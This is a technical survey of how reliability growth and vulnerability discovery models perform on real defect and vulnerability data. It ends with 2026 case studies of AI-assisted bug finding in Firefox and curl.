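Ullah, Morisio and Vetrò (2013) ran a much broader test in *A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models using defects data*. They collected 22 defect records from system tests, 10 from software in use and 18 from open-source projects, whose users report defects publicly. They fitted eight models to the first two-thirds of each record and forecast the rest. The table shows how often each model both fitted the first part well and came within 10 percent of the final defect count.

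| Model | System tests (22) | Software in use (10) | Open source (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musa–Okumoto | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Ohba's inflection S-shaped | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Goel–Okumoto | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Logistic | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Yamada exponential | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Gompertz | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Delayed S-shaped | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Generalized Goel | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The Musa–Okumoto model did best on company software but failed on all but one of the open-source records. Ullah and colleagues recommend the Gompertz model, another S-shaped curve, for open source, though it succeeded on fewer than half of the records.

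How closely a model fit the data was a poor guide to how well it forecast the final defect count. On the open-source records, R², which measures how closely a curve follows the data, was close to 1 (a perfect match) for seven of the eight models. None of those seven forecast the final count to within 10 percent on more than 8 of the 18 records.

The 10 percent target is also fairly easy to meet, because the final count includes every defect found before the forecast. Tandem's four releases were among the 22 system tests. Two-thirds of the way through Release 1, testers had found 90 of the eventual 100 defects. A forecast that they would find no more would have put the total only 10 percent too low.

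These scores concern the end of the record and do not test any estimate of the faults still undiscovered at that point. Musa–Okumoto, the most successful model on company software, has no final total and so gives no such estimate. In the system tests, the delayed S-shaped, logistic, Gompertz and generalized Goel models all tended to forecast too few defects. Because their curves level off, they would be expected to forecast too few if hard-to-find faults keep appearing after the easy ones have gone.

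### Eighty-eight open-source projects

Mičko, Chren and Rossi (2022), in *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software*, fitted nine models to 88 GitHub projects with a total of 383,788 reported defects. The log-logistic model, whose failure intensity can rise before it falls, had the highest average R², at 0.979. Three others, including the Weibull model, averaged above 0.97. The Goel–Okumoto model averaged 0.935, and its delayed S-shaped variant had the lowest average, at 0.896.

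The ranking of the models varied with the type of project. Most models fitted databases and data-analysis tools worse than other projects, but one modified version of the Goel–Okumoto curve averaged 0.988 on them. Mičko and colleagues excluded individual releases with fewer than 20 reported defects because the models fitted them so poorly.

Mičko and colleagues conclude that growth models apply well to open-source software, but their evidence shows only how well the models fit the data. They advise analysts to test first for reliability growth, meaning that failures are becoming less frequent, because the models may give unreasonable results without it. They do not report how many of the 88 projects passed such a test.

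A high R² is not enough to show that a model predicts defects well, because almost any rising line fits a cumulative defect count fairly closely. A straight line through Tandem's Release 1 data has an R² of 0.98, about the same as the average for the best model in the open-source study. Yet a straight line describes a program that never improves and has no limit to its defects.

Mičko and colleagues acknowledge that a model may fit the data well but predict badly. They cite a study of five open-source projects by Rahmani and others, which found that the Weibull model had the best fit of the three models compared but the worst forecasts.

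### The Space Shuttle's flight software

The Space Shuttle's flight software offered unusually good conditions for a growth model. Its approximately 420,000 lines of code controlled the engines, steering and landing. But its developers kept adding features, and NASA received more than 15 versions after 1980. In *Applying Reliability Models to the Space Shuttle*, Schneidewind and Keller used a model that assumes developers change a program only to repair observed failures. The whole system did not satisfy this assumption, so the team at IBM divided it into smaller parts that came closer to satisfying it.

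IBM's records made this possible. According to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), IBM recorded the version and the lines of code that contained each fault, how long it had been there and why nobody had found it sooner. Testing of the Shuttle software also ran around the clock for years, so each 30-day period represented the same amount of execution.

An IBM team compared several models on a history of about 100 failures, making forecasts as of six dates between 1986 and 1989. Schneidewind's model appeared to be the most accurate. It uses the Goel–Okumoto curve but can leave early periods out of the fit when recent ones give better results. Its forecasts of the average time between failures were about 15 percent too short, a modest error that understated the software's reliability.

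*Applying reliability models to the maintenance of Space Shuttle software* (Schneidewind, 1992) gives separate results for three versions of the software. The forecasts use the first 20 periods of 30 days.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in periods 1–20 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Forecast for periods 21–30 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Actual in periods 21–30 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted remaining after period 20 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
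| Later found | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Recommended end of testing (period) | 53 | 54 | 63 |
| Last recorded failure (period) | 64 | 44 | 66 |

The forecasts for the next ten periods were good, but there were too few failures to test them severely. A version that averages 1.1 failures in ten periods will have two or fewer about 90 percent of the time. The estimates of remaining failures were accurate for the first two versions and less than half the true figure for the third.

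The model did worse as a guide to when testing could stop. Schneidewind recommended stopping once only 0.1 percent of the predicted total failures remained, which for these versions meant an average of about 0.01 failures still to come. If the model had been right, each version would have had roughly a 1 percent chance of failing after that point, but two of the three failed.

*Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software* (Schneidewind, 1997) compared 18 predictions with what happened and found an average error of 23 percent. Several of the predictions came from the same fitted curve, so the 18 are not independent. The failure counts show that the paper reused the three earlier versions. For the third, it fitted the curve after 18 periods instead of 20 and ignored the first five. The software had not failed in periods 19 and 20, but the predicted number remaining rose from 1.7 in the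 earlier fit to 7.4 in the new one. The number later found was 4.

To score estimates of remaining failures, Schneidewind had to assume that a version had none left if it had run for years without a new one. But the first version ran without a failure from period 14 to period 63, or 1,500 days of execution, and then failed in period 64. An analyst who stopped recording failures at period 60 would have marked the correct forecast of one remaining failure as wrong.

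*Using Software Reliability Growth Models in Practice* (Almering, van Genuchten and colleagues, 2007) reports that the models predicted remaining faults during the final tests of three embedded software projects and helped managers make decisions. By contrast, *Some Successful Approaches to Software Reliability Modeling in Industry* (2005) describes improvised test environments as a widespread obstacle to using growth models at Lucent Technologies.

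### Machine-learning forecasts

Some recent studies replace the growth curve with a general forecasting model. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (Yim, 2025) used seven years of monthly outage counts from machine-learning services with billions of users. Yim developed the forecasts on the first year and tested them on the other six, so the scores measure prediction instead of fit. TimesFM, a large model trained on many kinds of time series, forecast the next month's total outages between 1.3 and 12.4 percent more accurately than the next best method.

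Yim examined eight causes of outage, and no single method was best for all of them. For one cause, Yim forecast monthly outages in the seventh year up to 12 months ahead, and the best method's errors stayed below 6 percent.

Yim rejected the simplest classical growth models because their curves fitted the outage data poorly, and left them out of the forecasting comparison, which tested TimesFM against moving averages and similar standard methods. The study therefore gives good evidence that a machine-learning model can forecast near-term outages, but it does not directly measure how much such a model improves on a growth model. Outage counts also do not show how many defects remain, partly because operating mistakes cause outages too.

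*Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling* (2025) applies deep learning across projects. Data from finished projects could help with a new program that has little data of its own. But those data count only the faults that people eventually found, so a model trained on them learns to predict how many faults will be found rather than how many exist.

### What failure-free testing can support

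Engineers of safety-critical systems sometimes need evidence of extremely low failure rates. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) showed that testing can provide little of this evidence, even when the program never fails during the tests.

Suppose that a program has run for t hours without failing. Assume that its failure rate λ is constant and that, before the test, the engineers had no reason to favour one value of λ over another. The chance of a failure-free test is e^(−λt), so the result makes high rates implausible but leaves a range of low ones open. Averaging over that range gives the probability that the program will survive a further x hours:

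t / (t + x)

When x equals t, the probability is one half, so a program that has completed a test without failing has only an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing.

For a flight-control system, the target might be one failure in a billion hours. The program would need a billion failure-free hours of testing, about 114,000 years, before it had even a 50 percent chance of running another billion hours without failure. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 114 years. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

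Engineers with good prior reasons to expect a low failure rate can justify more confidence, but the extra confidence comes from those reasons, not from the test. A growth model can extend a falling failure rate to any level, but only by assuming that the trend continues far beyond the data. Littlewood's records showed that a program that fails during testing and needs repairs takes even longer to reach a given target.

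The National Research Council accepted this limit for the Shuttle, noting that demonstrating failure probabilities of 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹ per hour would require testing for much longer than the software's lifetime. It recommended relying instead on a controlled development process whose past results engineers had measured. Safety guidance quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* gives no instructions for using forecasts based on measures such as the defect detection rate, because the available methods did not produce results that engineers could trust.

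## Growth curves fitted to security vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can use to violate a security policy, for example by reading another customer's records. Since the early 2000s, researchers have fitted growth curves, which they call vulnerability discovery models, to the dates on which people found or disclosed vulnerabilities. Several of these curves are also used for ordinary defects, but the data for vulnerabilities are much poorer. Tandem's testers logged their processor hours, but nobody logs the hours that people around the world spend looking for vulnerabilities in Windows.

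### Finders who choose where to look

*Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) notes that vulnerabilities, unlike many ordinary faults, usually don't cause obvious failures in normal use. Somebody has to search for them, such as an employee, a paid researcher or a criminal. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) points out that vulnerability reports don't include how many people searched, for how long or with what skill.

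The amount of searching also changes with a product's popularity. Alhazmi and Malaiya, in *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process* (2005), argue that finding a vulnerability in a widely installed system brings a greater reward, so people search harder as market share grows. The change can be large. According to Clark, Frei and colleagues, in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), people found 28 vulnerabilities in Windows XP in its first year and 119 in a single year six years after its release. A growth model fitted to those counts would show reliability declining, even though Microsoft was repairing vulnerabilities throughout.

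The dates are uncertain too. Databases record when a vulnerability became public, which may be long after someone found it, and an attacker who finds one may tell nobody. Rescorla used ICAT, a US government index that later became the National Vulnerability Database. Its dates were generally within a month or two of first publication, but they were clustered. One month's 51 entries included 9 for a single product, and many entries were dated 31 December 1999, probably because of an end-of-year clean-up.

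### The main curves

Ross Anderson's thermodynamic model extends the argument by Brady, Anderson and Ball that a program's failure rate falls about as fast as 1/t. Anderson treated this limit as an approximate equality and added a factor γ, because outside users running a trial version find fewer faults than the developer's own testers. The discovery rate is then k/(γt), where k is a constant, and the cumulative number found is

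Ω(t) = (k/γ) ln(Ct)

where C is another constant. Like the Musa–Okumoto logarithmic curve, this one has no final total. Anderson used this kind of reasoning to argue that attackers have an advantage, since an attacker needs only one vulnerability and a defender has to find them all.

Rescorla tried two simple trends. In the first, the discovery rate changes in a straight line, Bt + K, so the cumulative curve is quadratic:

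Ω(t) = Bt²/2 + Kt

If B is negative, the rate reaches zero at t = −K/B and the cumulative count then starts to fall, which a real cumulative count cannot do. The formula is therefore only useful over a limited period. Rescorla's second, exponential trend is the Goel–Okumoto curve, written here as N(1 − e^(−λt)).

Alhazmi and Malaiya wanted a curve that reflected a product's rise and fall in popularity. Few people search a new system. More do so as its user base grows, and interest fades once a successor appears. They represented this with the equation

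dΩ/dt = AΩ(B − Ω)

The factor Ω, which rises over time, stands in for the growing user base. The factor B − Ω is the number still to be found. Separating the variables and integrating gives

ln(Ω / (B − Ω)) = ABt + constant

and solving for Ω gives the logistic curve

Ω(t) = B / (BCe^(−ABt) + 1)

where C depends on the starting point. The curve levels off at B and is steepest when half of that number have been found, at a rate of AB²/4. Suppose B is 100, A is 0.002 per month and C is 0.19. The curve starts at 5, because a starting value of zero would keep the discovery rate at zero forever. It reaches 50 after about 15 months, when people are finding five a month, and 99 after three years.

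The equation has no term for declining interest. Ω never falls, so all of the later slowdown in the model comes from a shrinking supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities. If the supply were endless and the number of people searching rose and then fell, the discovery curve could have exactly the same S shape. Alhazmi and Malaiya accordingly define B as the number of vulnerabilities that people will eventually find, and attribute the levelling off to both reduced attention and a smaller remaining pool.

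They fitted these curves, along with Musa–Okumoto, to three operating systems. The table compares the two estimates of the total.

| System | Known vulnerabilities | Logistic total | Exponential total | Curves that passed the test of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 95 | 50 | 49 | 5,630 | Logistic only |
| Red Hat Linux 6.2 | 118 | 125 | 5,630 | All except Anderson's |
| Windows XP | 88 | 108 | 5,629 | All except Anderson's |

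For Windows XP, the logistic curve implies that about 20 vulnerabilities remain to be found and the exponential curve implies about 5,500, yet both passed the goodness-of-fit test comfortably. Rescorla's quadratic curve fit best, but it gives no final total because its discovery rate keeps rising, in this case from about 1.5 to 2.1 vulnerabilities a month.

The exponential model's estimated total is almost identical for three very different systems, which suggests that the fitting algorithm hardly moved from its starting value. When the cumulative count of vulnerabilities rises in a nearly straight line, the data determine little more than the product Nλ, as with the infinite estimates from the Jelinski–Moranda model.

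The test of fit was also weak. Alhazmi and Malaiya applied a chi-square test to cumulative totals, but the test assumes independent counts, and even a poor model can follow cumulative totals closely.

Anderson's curve did not fit the data for any of the three systems, and its early values were negative. This may be due more to how time was measured than to the theory. In Anderson's model, t is the number of tests, but Alhazmi and Malaiya used months since release. If few people search a system for vulnerabilities in its first months, calendar time greatly overstates the early testing.

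### The dispute over depletion

Rescorla asked whether finding and publishing vulnerabilities makes people safer. Publication helps attackers break into computers whose owners haven't installed the patch, but it also removes a vulnerability that an attacker might have found independently. The answer depends on whether searching noticeably reduces the number of vulnerabilities in a program. If years of searching barely reduce it, two people will rarely find the same vulnerability, and publication will do more harm than good.

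Rescorla counted the vulnerabilities reported in each quarter for four products and tested for a trend. The P-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least as strong as the one observed if the true rate were constant. The half-lives follow from Rescorla's fitted exponential rates.

| Product | Vulnerabilities | P-value, straight line | P-value, Goel–Okumoto | Estimated half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
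| Windows NT 4.0 | 111 | 0.59 | fit failed | – |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | 106 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 8.4 years |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | 39 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 2.1 years |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | 51 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1.7 years |

Rescorla's records were too short to exclude either a constant discovery rate or a rapid decline. None of the P-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so a constant rate remains possible. The best estimate for Red Hat has the rate halving every 1.7 years, but the standard error is almost as large as the estimate.

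These results are compatible with the good fits that Alhazmi and Malaiya obtained. Rescorla asked whether the discovery rate had changed, while Alhazmi and Malaiya asked whether a curve stayed close to the cumulative total. A curve can fit that total closely even when vulnerabilities are discovered at a constant rate.

Rescorla also grouped vulnerabilities from many products by the year in which the faulty code first appeared. Of the four groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all 1,391 vulnerabilities gave a half-life of a little under three years, but pooling exaggerates depletion. The data ended in 2003, so a product released in 2000 could not yet have had a five-year-old vulnerability, and old vulnerabilities were bound to look scarce. The decline was slightly slower for severe vulnerabilities alone. Rescorla could not adjust for effort, because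 the only available measure of it was the number of vulnerabilities found.

Ozment and Schechter replied with a more careful record of a single operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers had long given priority to security. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and examined old versions of the source code by hand to find when each one had entered. Of the 140, 87 were already present in the first version they studied. Following only those 87 avoids the problem of new code, because later changes could not add to that group.

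Reports of these original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Half of the 87 took at least 2.6 years to find. The true median time to discovery is probably longer, because any vulnerabilities still undiscovered would raise it. When Ozment and Schechter divided the study into eighths, the counts were so noisy that a straight line, an exponential curve or an S-shaped curve could each have fitted them.

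They then tried seven reliability growth models, using u-plots and related tests to check one-step-ahead forecasts and a separate test to check fit. Only the logarithmic model passed. Its estimated rate fell from 0.051 reports a day to 0.024, or from one every 20 days to one every 42.

Ozment and Schechter also report an estimate from this model that people had found 67.6 percent of the original vulnerabilities, which implies a total of about 129, with 42 still undiscovered. But a logarithmic curve rises without limit, so the percentage must depend on a further assumption about where to stop. A curve with the two fitted rates would produce another 42 reports in about six years and then continue past that number. The two-period formula based on the Goel–Okumoto curve gives a total of 112, with 26 undiscovered. The decline in the reporting rate is much better supported than either estimate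 of how many remain.

The decline could be due to depletion or to less searching, and Ozment and Schechter warn that they couldn't measure effort. Over the first seven release periods, developers repaired 73 vulnerabilities, 55 of them original. Over the last eight, they repaired 67, of which 32 were original. Reports for the system as a whole held up fairly well, which is some evidence against a general loss of interest in OpenBSD, though people may still have shifted their attention to the newer code. Repaired vulnerabilities in newer code rose from 18 to 35, which shows that new code largely replaced the vulnerabilities that repairs removed.

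The counting rules could have exaggerated the decline. OpenBSD includes programs written by other groups, which sometimes released one update that repaired several secret vulnerabilities. Ozment and Schechter often lacked the information to separate these, so they counted each bundle as one vulnerability and dated it by its newest identifiable flaw. They warn that the lower count could make depletion look faster than it was. The dating rule could have the same effect, because it counts a bundle containing one original flaw and one newer flaw as newer, and such bundles become more likely as new code accumulates.

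Ozment and Schechter criticized Rescorla's data because ICAT often omitted older versions affected by a vulnerability. ICAT did make this error, but it would tend to create a false decline in an old product's record, so it can't explain why Rescorla didn't find one. Small samples and the choice of systems are more likely explanations. In describing Rescorla's study, Ozment and Schechter also list Red Hat 6.2 instead of 7.0 and report a decline for that version, with the caution that other factors might explain it.

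Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* and added 1,630 vulnerabilities from the Firefox browser. They dated each vulnerability automatically by tracing the lines changed by its fix back to the release that introduced them. Their OpenBSD record contains 263 vulnerabilities, 114 of which were discovered after the earlier study. The discovery rate fell from about 20 a year up to 2005 to about 8 a year afterwards, so the decline continued for the system as a whole.

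The number of vulnerabilities per line of code also fell in almost every OpenBSD release, mostly because developers repaired old code. In newly written code it fluctuated without a clear improvement, and Shi and colleagues conclude that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code.

Part of the measured improvement is an artefact of when the study ended. Shi and colleagues counted a vulnerability as present at a given date only if someone had found it by 2020. The number of undiscovered vulnerabilities therefore falls to zero at the end of the record, even if flaws remain in the code. A tenth of OpenBSD's vulnerabilities had lasted more than 7.3 years, so the counts for releases from the 2010s were probably still incomplete. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this undercount for recent releases. They did not fit a growth curve, and effort was unobserved, as it had been in 2006.

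### The honeymoon effect

Clark and colleagues studied 700 releases of 38 popular products and found that, for 62 percent of releases, the time from release to the first publicly reported vulnerability was longer than the time from the first to the second. The median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. A constant discovery rate would give 50 percent and a ratio of 1. If easy vulnerabilities were found first, the discovery rate would fall and both figures should be lower than that.

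Clark and colleagues call this quiet start a honeymoon and attribute it to the time people need to learn a new release before they can find its weaknesses. As evidence, they report that in 77 percent of releases, the first vulnerability found also affected earlier versions. Those vulnerabilities had gone unnoticed in at least one previous release, so they were not easy to find. The honeymoon ratio was also almost twice as high when the first vulnerability was in new code, as one would expect if unfamiliar code takes longer to search.

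Other explanations are possible. The first discovery may attract more searchers or indicate where to look for similar faults, a possibility raised in the paper. Disclosing vulnerabilities in batches would also shorten the wait for the second one, even if the rate of discovery never changed. About a fifth of the first vulnerabilities were already public when the new release appeared, and including those as immediate discoveries reduces the median ratio to 1.0.

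The honeymoon is evidence against any model whose discovery rate is highest on the day of release, including Goel–Okumoto and the logarithmic curve. It is compatible with a later decline such as the one in OpenBSD, because the median honeymoon lasted only 110 days, while Ozment and Schechter's record covers seven and a half years. A slow start followed by a long decline would be consistent with both studies, but modeling it would require a curve with at least three parameters.

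### An independent test on browsers

Most tests of these models came from the people who proposed them. These tests usually fitted the whole record once and often combined versions of a product whose code may differ considerably. *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2013) tested eight models on 30 releases of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari. It counted vulnerabilities under several definitions, treated each release separately and refitted every model each month from the sixth month after release.

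Nguyen and Massacci gave a fit one point if its P-value was at least 0.8, half a point if it was between 0.05 and 0.8, and nothing if it was lower. They rejected models that averaged less than half a point, including Anderson's model and Rescorla's quadratic. Over the browsers' whole recorded lives, Anderson's model failed for about 90 percent of releases and the quadratic for about 70 percent. The quadratic had been the best of the five curves for Windows XP, so a ranking from one product may not hold for another.

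A straight line was the best model during a release's first 12 months, including for forecasts 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, although its 12-month forecasts only just reached the required standard. The logistic curve was best from month 13 to month 36. No model performed well after three years, and none gave good forecasts 24 months ahead, whatever the release's age.

A straight line has no final total, so in the first year the discovery curve gives no usable estimate of how many vulnerabilities remain. The logistic curve levels off at a total, but this may again be because researchers lost interest, not because few vulnerabilities remained. Nguyen and Massacci note that researchers no longer looked for vulnerabilities in Firefox 2.0, and that new ones were found only as a by-product of work on later versions. They also observe that most recent releases lasted less than a year, so many would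 be obsolete before the logistic curve became the better choice.

Even the logistic model often failed. Of 3,895 fits, 1,526 were good, 1,463 were inconclusive, and the test rejected the other 906 (23 percent). The forecasts were also scored more leniently than it appears because the scores, like those of Ullah and colleagues, include data from before the forecast. Nguyen and Massacci scored a three-month forecast made at month 12 against the cumulative record from the start through month 15.

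### Models that include effort

Alhazmi and Malaiya also tried replacing calendar time with a measure of use, based on how many computers ran a system and for how long. That model fitted very well, but the data were hard to collect. The number of users is also only a rough guide to the number of people searching for vulnerabilities.

A covariate model uses effort records directly. Covariates are additional measurements that may explain the vulnerability counts, such as hours spent with each testing tool. No suitable public data existed, so Sorrentino, Silva and colleagues created their own for *Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation* (2022). They attacked Juice Shop, an imitation online store that security trainers had deliberately made vulnerable. Over eight sessions of about five hours each, they found 43 vulnerabilities and recorded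 the time spent on two testing programs, ZAP and Burp Suite, and on manual inspection.

In their model, a vulnerability that has survived the earlier sessions has a probability of discovery in session i of

1 − (1 − h(i))^g, where g = e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃)

Here h(i) is a baseline probability, the x values are the times spent on the three activities, and the β values measure how much each activity helps. If h is 0.1 and the session's work makes g equal to 2, the probability rises from 10 to 19 percent. The expected count for the session is this probability times the chance that a vulnerability went undetected in all earlier sessions, times the total number that unlimited testing would find. A manager could use the fitted β values to decide which tool to spend more time on.

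Sorrentino and colleagues report that covariate models predicted later sessions more accurately than the logistic curve and also fitted better after a penalty for their extra parameters. But the data consisted of only eight counts, and even the simplest covariate model has five unknowns.

The measure of effort is also a problem. The recorded times add up to 43 minutes, although the eight sessions took about 40 hours. For manual inspection, the researchers timed themselves repeating the steps that led to each vulnerability. This method mostly leaves out unsuccessful searching, and the total tends to rise whenever they find more vulnerabilities, which makes effort look like a better predictor than it is. Real forecasts are also difficult, since nobody can know in advance how long the successful searches will take. Logging all testing time, including unsuccessful searches, would avoid both problems.

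### Forecasts for 2026

Some forecasters predict the yearly number of new entries in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalogue that gives each vulnerability an identifier. These totals cover all software, old and new, so they don't indicate how many vulnerabilities remain in any one program. However, they show how a forecast can fail when people change how they search for vulnerabilities.

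In February 2026, FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, published a median forecast of 59,427 CVE entries for the year. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the count through April was 46 percent above the projected level. In June, FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000.

Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, had counted 57,883 entries by the end of August, almost as many as the February forecast for the whole year. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by mid-November one tracker had counted 97,664 and another 100,222, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The higher count exceeded the February forecast by 69 percent and the June forecast by 52 percent, with almost seven weeks of the year left.

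FIRST's forecasters attributed the early rise to changes in how people find and report vulnerabilities, not to a general decline in software quality. An analyst quoted by Cornelißen attributed most of the year's increase to searches with AI tools. Some of the growth may also have come from reporting alone, because the CVE Program had allowed more organizations to issue identifiers.

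## When the testing method is exhausted before the faults are

The 2026 forecasts of CVE entries failed because people began searching in a new way. Forecasts for a single program can fail for the same reason. A detection rate depends on the testing method as well as the fault, and a fault that one method finds in a day may be impossible to find with another. A tester who only fills in on-screen forms will never trigger a fault in the code that imports files. A discovery curve therefore levels off at the number of faults the current method can reach, which may be far below the number in the program.

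### Two methods on one program

Suppose a program has 500 faults. Method A can reach 100 of them, each with a detection rate of 0.5 per month, and can't reach the other 400. After ten months, testers have found 99 faults, 92 of them in the first five months and 7 in the next five. The Goel–Okumoto curve fits this record almost perfectly. It estimates a total of 100 faults, with about one still undiscovered, and forecasts 0.3 discoveries for the eleventh month. If the testers continue with method A, that forecast will be accurate, and a u-plot will show nothing wrong.

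Now suppose that they switch to method B, which reaches the other 400 faults at the same rate of 0.5 per month. In the first month they should find

400(1 − e^(−0.5)) = 157

This is almost 600 times the forecast. After ten months with method B they will have found about 397 of the 400, and a new fit will give an estimate of about three remaining. That estimate covers only the faults that A or B can find.

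The hard-to-find faults discussed earlier have low detection rates, so more testing of the same kind eventually finds some of them. The 400 faults here have a detection rate of zero under method A, so more testing with A will never find them. The two cases look the same in the test record, because a rate of one in a million per month is indistinguishable from zero over ten months.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated, partly random inputs and watching for crashes. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, report that Google had run fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines since 2016 and found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in open-source projects. They then ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs to measure how the number of discoveries grows with the amount of fuzzing.

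To estimate what more machines would achieve, the researchers rescaled the recorded times, so that a discovery after 60 minutes on one machine counted as a discovery after 30 minutes on two. This ignores the overhead of coordinating machines, so it makes extra machines look more useful than they are. Even so, each doubling of the number of machines added only about as many new vulnerabilities as the previous doubling. Finding the known vulnerabilities again in half the time took only twice as many machines.

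Their explanation uses the same mathematics as Miller's family of models, with inputs in place of hours. If each input has a probability pᵢ of triggering fault i, the expected number of faults found after n inputs is

Böhme and Falk simulated up to 1,000 faults whose chances of discovery in the first round of fuzzing ranged from certain to one in four billion. If a round lasts a month, their assumptions imply about 45 discoveries in the first month and fewer than 4 in the twelfth. After twelve months, the fuzzer would have found about 140 faults, 110 in the first six months and 30 in the next six. Under the Goel–Okumoto model, the estimate of remaining faults would be 11, but the true number would be 860. A million months of fuzzing would still leave about 350 undiscovered.

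Adding machines is therefore a poor way to find out whether a plateau means few faults are left. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's fuzzers stop finding bugs, and that running them on 100 times as many machines for a month finds five more. Under their law, an attacker who then used 100 times as many machines again, or 250 million, would find at most five further bugs.

In some of the programs that Böhme and Falk tested, code coverage had levelled off, and a fuzzer can't crash code that it never runs. Many of the open-source projects supplied starting inputs so thorough that the fuzzers almost stopped discovering new program behaviour soon after they began, so Böhme and Falk removed these inputs to leave something to measure. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

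Such a plateau can end without any change of method. On libxml2, a library that reads structured text files, coverage grew logarithmically at one rate and then at a faster one. Böhme and Falk confirmed the change by fuzzing the library for 90 days. A curve fitted to the first phase would not have predicted the second.

How hard a bug is to find also depends on the fuzzer. Böhme and Falk quote the researcher Cornelius Aschermann, who pointed out that better ways of generating inputs can reduce the effort of finding a bug by orders of magnitude. For example, a fuzzer that knows the grammar of a file format generates far fewer files that the program rejects at once.

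### Firefox in 2026

A new testing method can sharply increase the number of faults found, as it did in Firefox, although discoveries there had not reached a plateau. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the browser received 20 to 30 security fixes a month throughout 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April.

The increase followed the introduction of AI agents. Mozilla's engineers gave a language model part of the code, told it that this part contained a bug, and asked it to find the bug and build a test case. Because the agent could run its own tests, it could discard suspected bugs that it could not reproduce. The engineers began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and later moved to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

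| Source of the bugs fixed in April 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other older techniques | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

The rate of fixes in 2025 was steady, so fitting a growth model would have shown no reliability growth and probably no finite total. No curve had indicated that Firefox was nearly free of vulnerabilities. The simpler assumption that the coming months would resemble the previous ones was wrong. A forecast based on it would have been 20 to 30 fixes for April, too low by a factor of at least 14.

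Mozilla published 12 of the bug reports, chosen somewhat arbitrarily, and they include a 15-year-old bug and a 20-year-old one. Another bug appears only when a table has more than 65,535 rows, and fuzzers had missed it for years. Several others would help an attacker escape from Firefox's sandbox, the restricted process in which it displays web pages. Mozilla says fuzzing seldom finds such bugs.

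Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an elite human researcher reading the code could have found every bug the AI agents did. Few people have that skill, and their time is expensive. The agents made an existing kind of search much cheaper, so the jump in April reflects more effort as well as a new method. Older techniques were also still productive, supplying about 37 of April's bugs, more than Mozilla had fixed from all sources in a typical month of 2025.

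In the same post, published with Firefox 150, Mozilla declared that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could now find them all. It argued that Firefox's bugs should not be arbitrarily complex because developers build the browser in modules that people can understand. Any fixed version of a program does have a finite number of defects, but Mozilla did not give the number. The claim that defenders could find them all is a prediction, and the April record contains no measurement of how close Mozilla was to fulfilling it.

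Two weeks later, Mozilla acknowledged that it had not yet found all the latent bugs. In October, Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reported that Firefox 159 fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them high-severity. That release contained at least five times as many fixes as a typical month of 2025, although Mozilla was by then releasing a new version every two weeks. Mozilla's advisories show further security fixes in Firefox 160 and 161, both released in November.

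*Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla had begun to publish a separate advisory for each bug it found internally. The October total is therefore comparable to April's 423 bugs, but not to April's much smaller number of CVE entries.

The later discoveries don't refute Mozilla's claim, since a finite set can be very large and developers keep adding to it. But unless most of the October bugs were in code written since April, the spring searches missed a great many. The totals don't show which is true, because they don't include the bugs' ages.

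### curl in 2026

The developers of curl, a widely used program and code library for transferring data, record when each vulnerability entered the code. The *curl up 2026 summary*, by project founder Stenberg, says security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the eight to ten months before Mythos was tried.

The curl project received the results of a Mythos scan on 6 May. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's security team accepted only one, of low severity, along with about twenty ordinary bugs. Stenberg said the first tools had found more because there had been more bugs and they had been easier to find, and that new bugs were slowly becoming harder to find. He predicted that better tools and new ways of prompting the existing ones would find more vulnerabilities, and did not take the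 slowdown as a sign that curl was running out of them.

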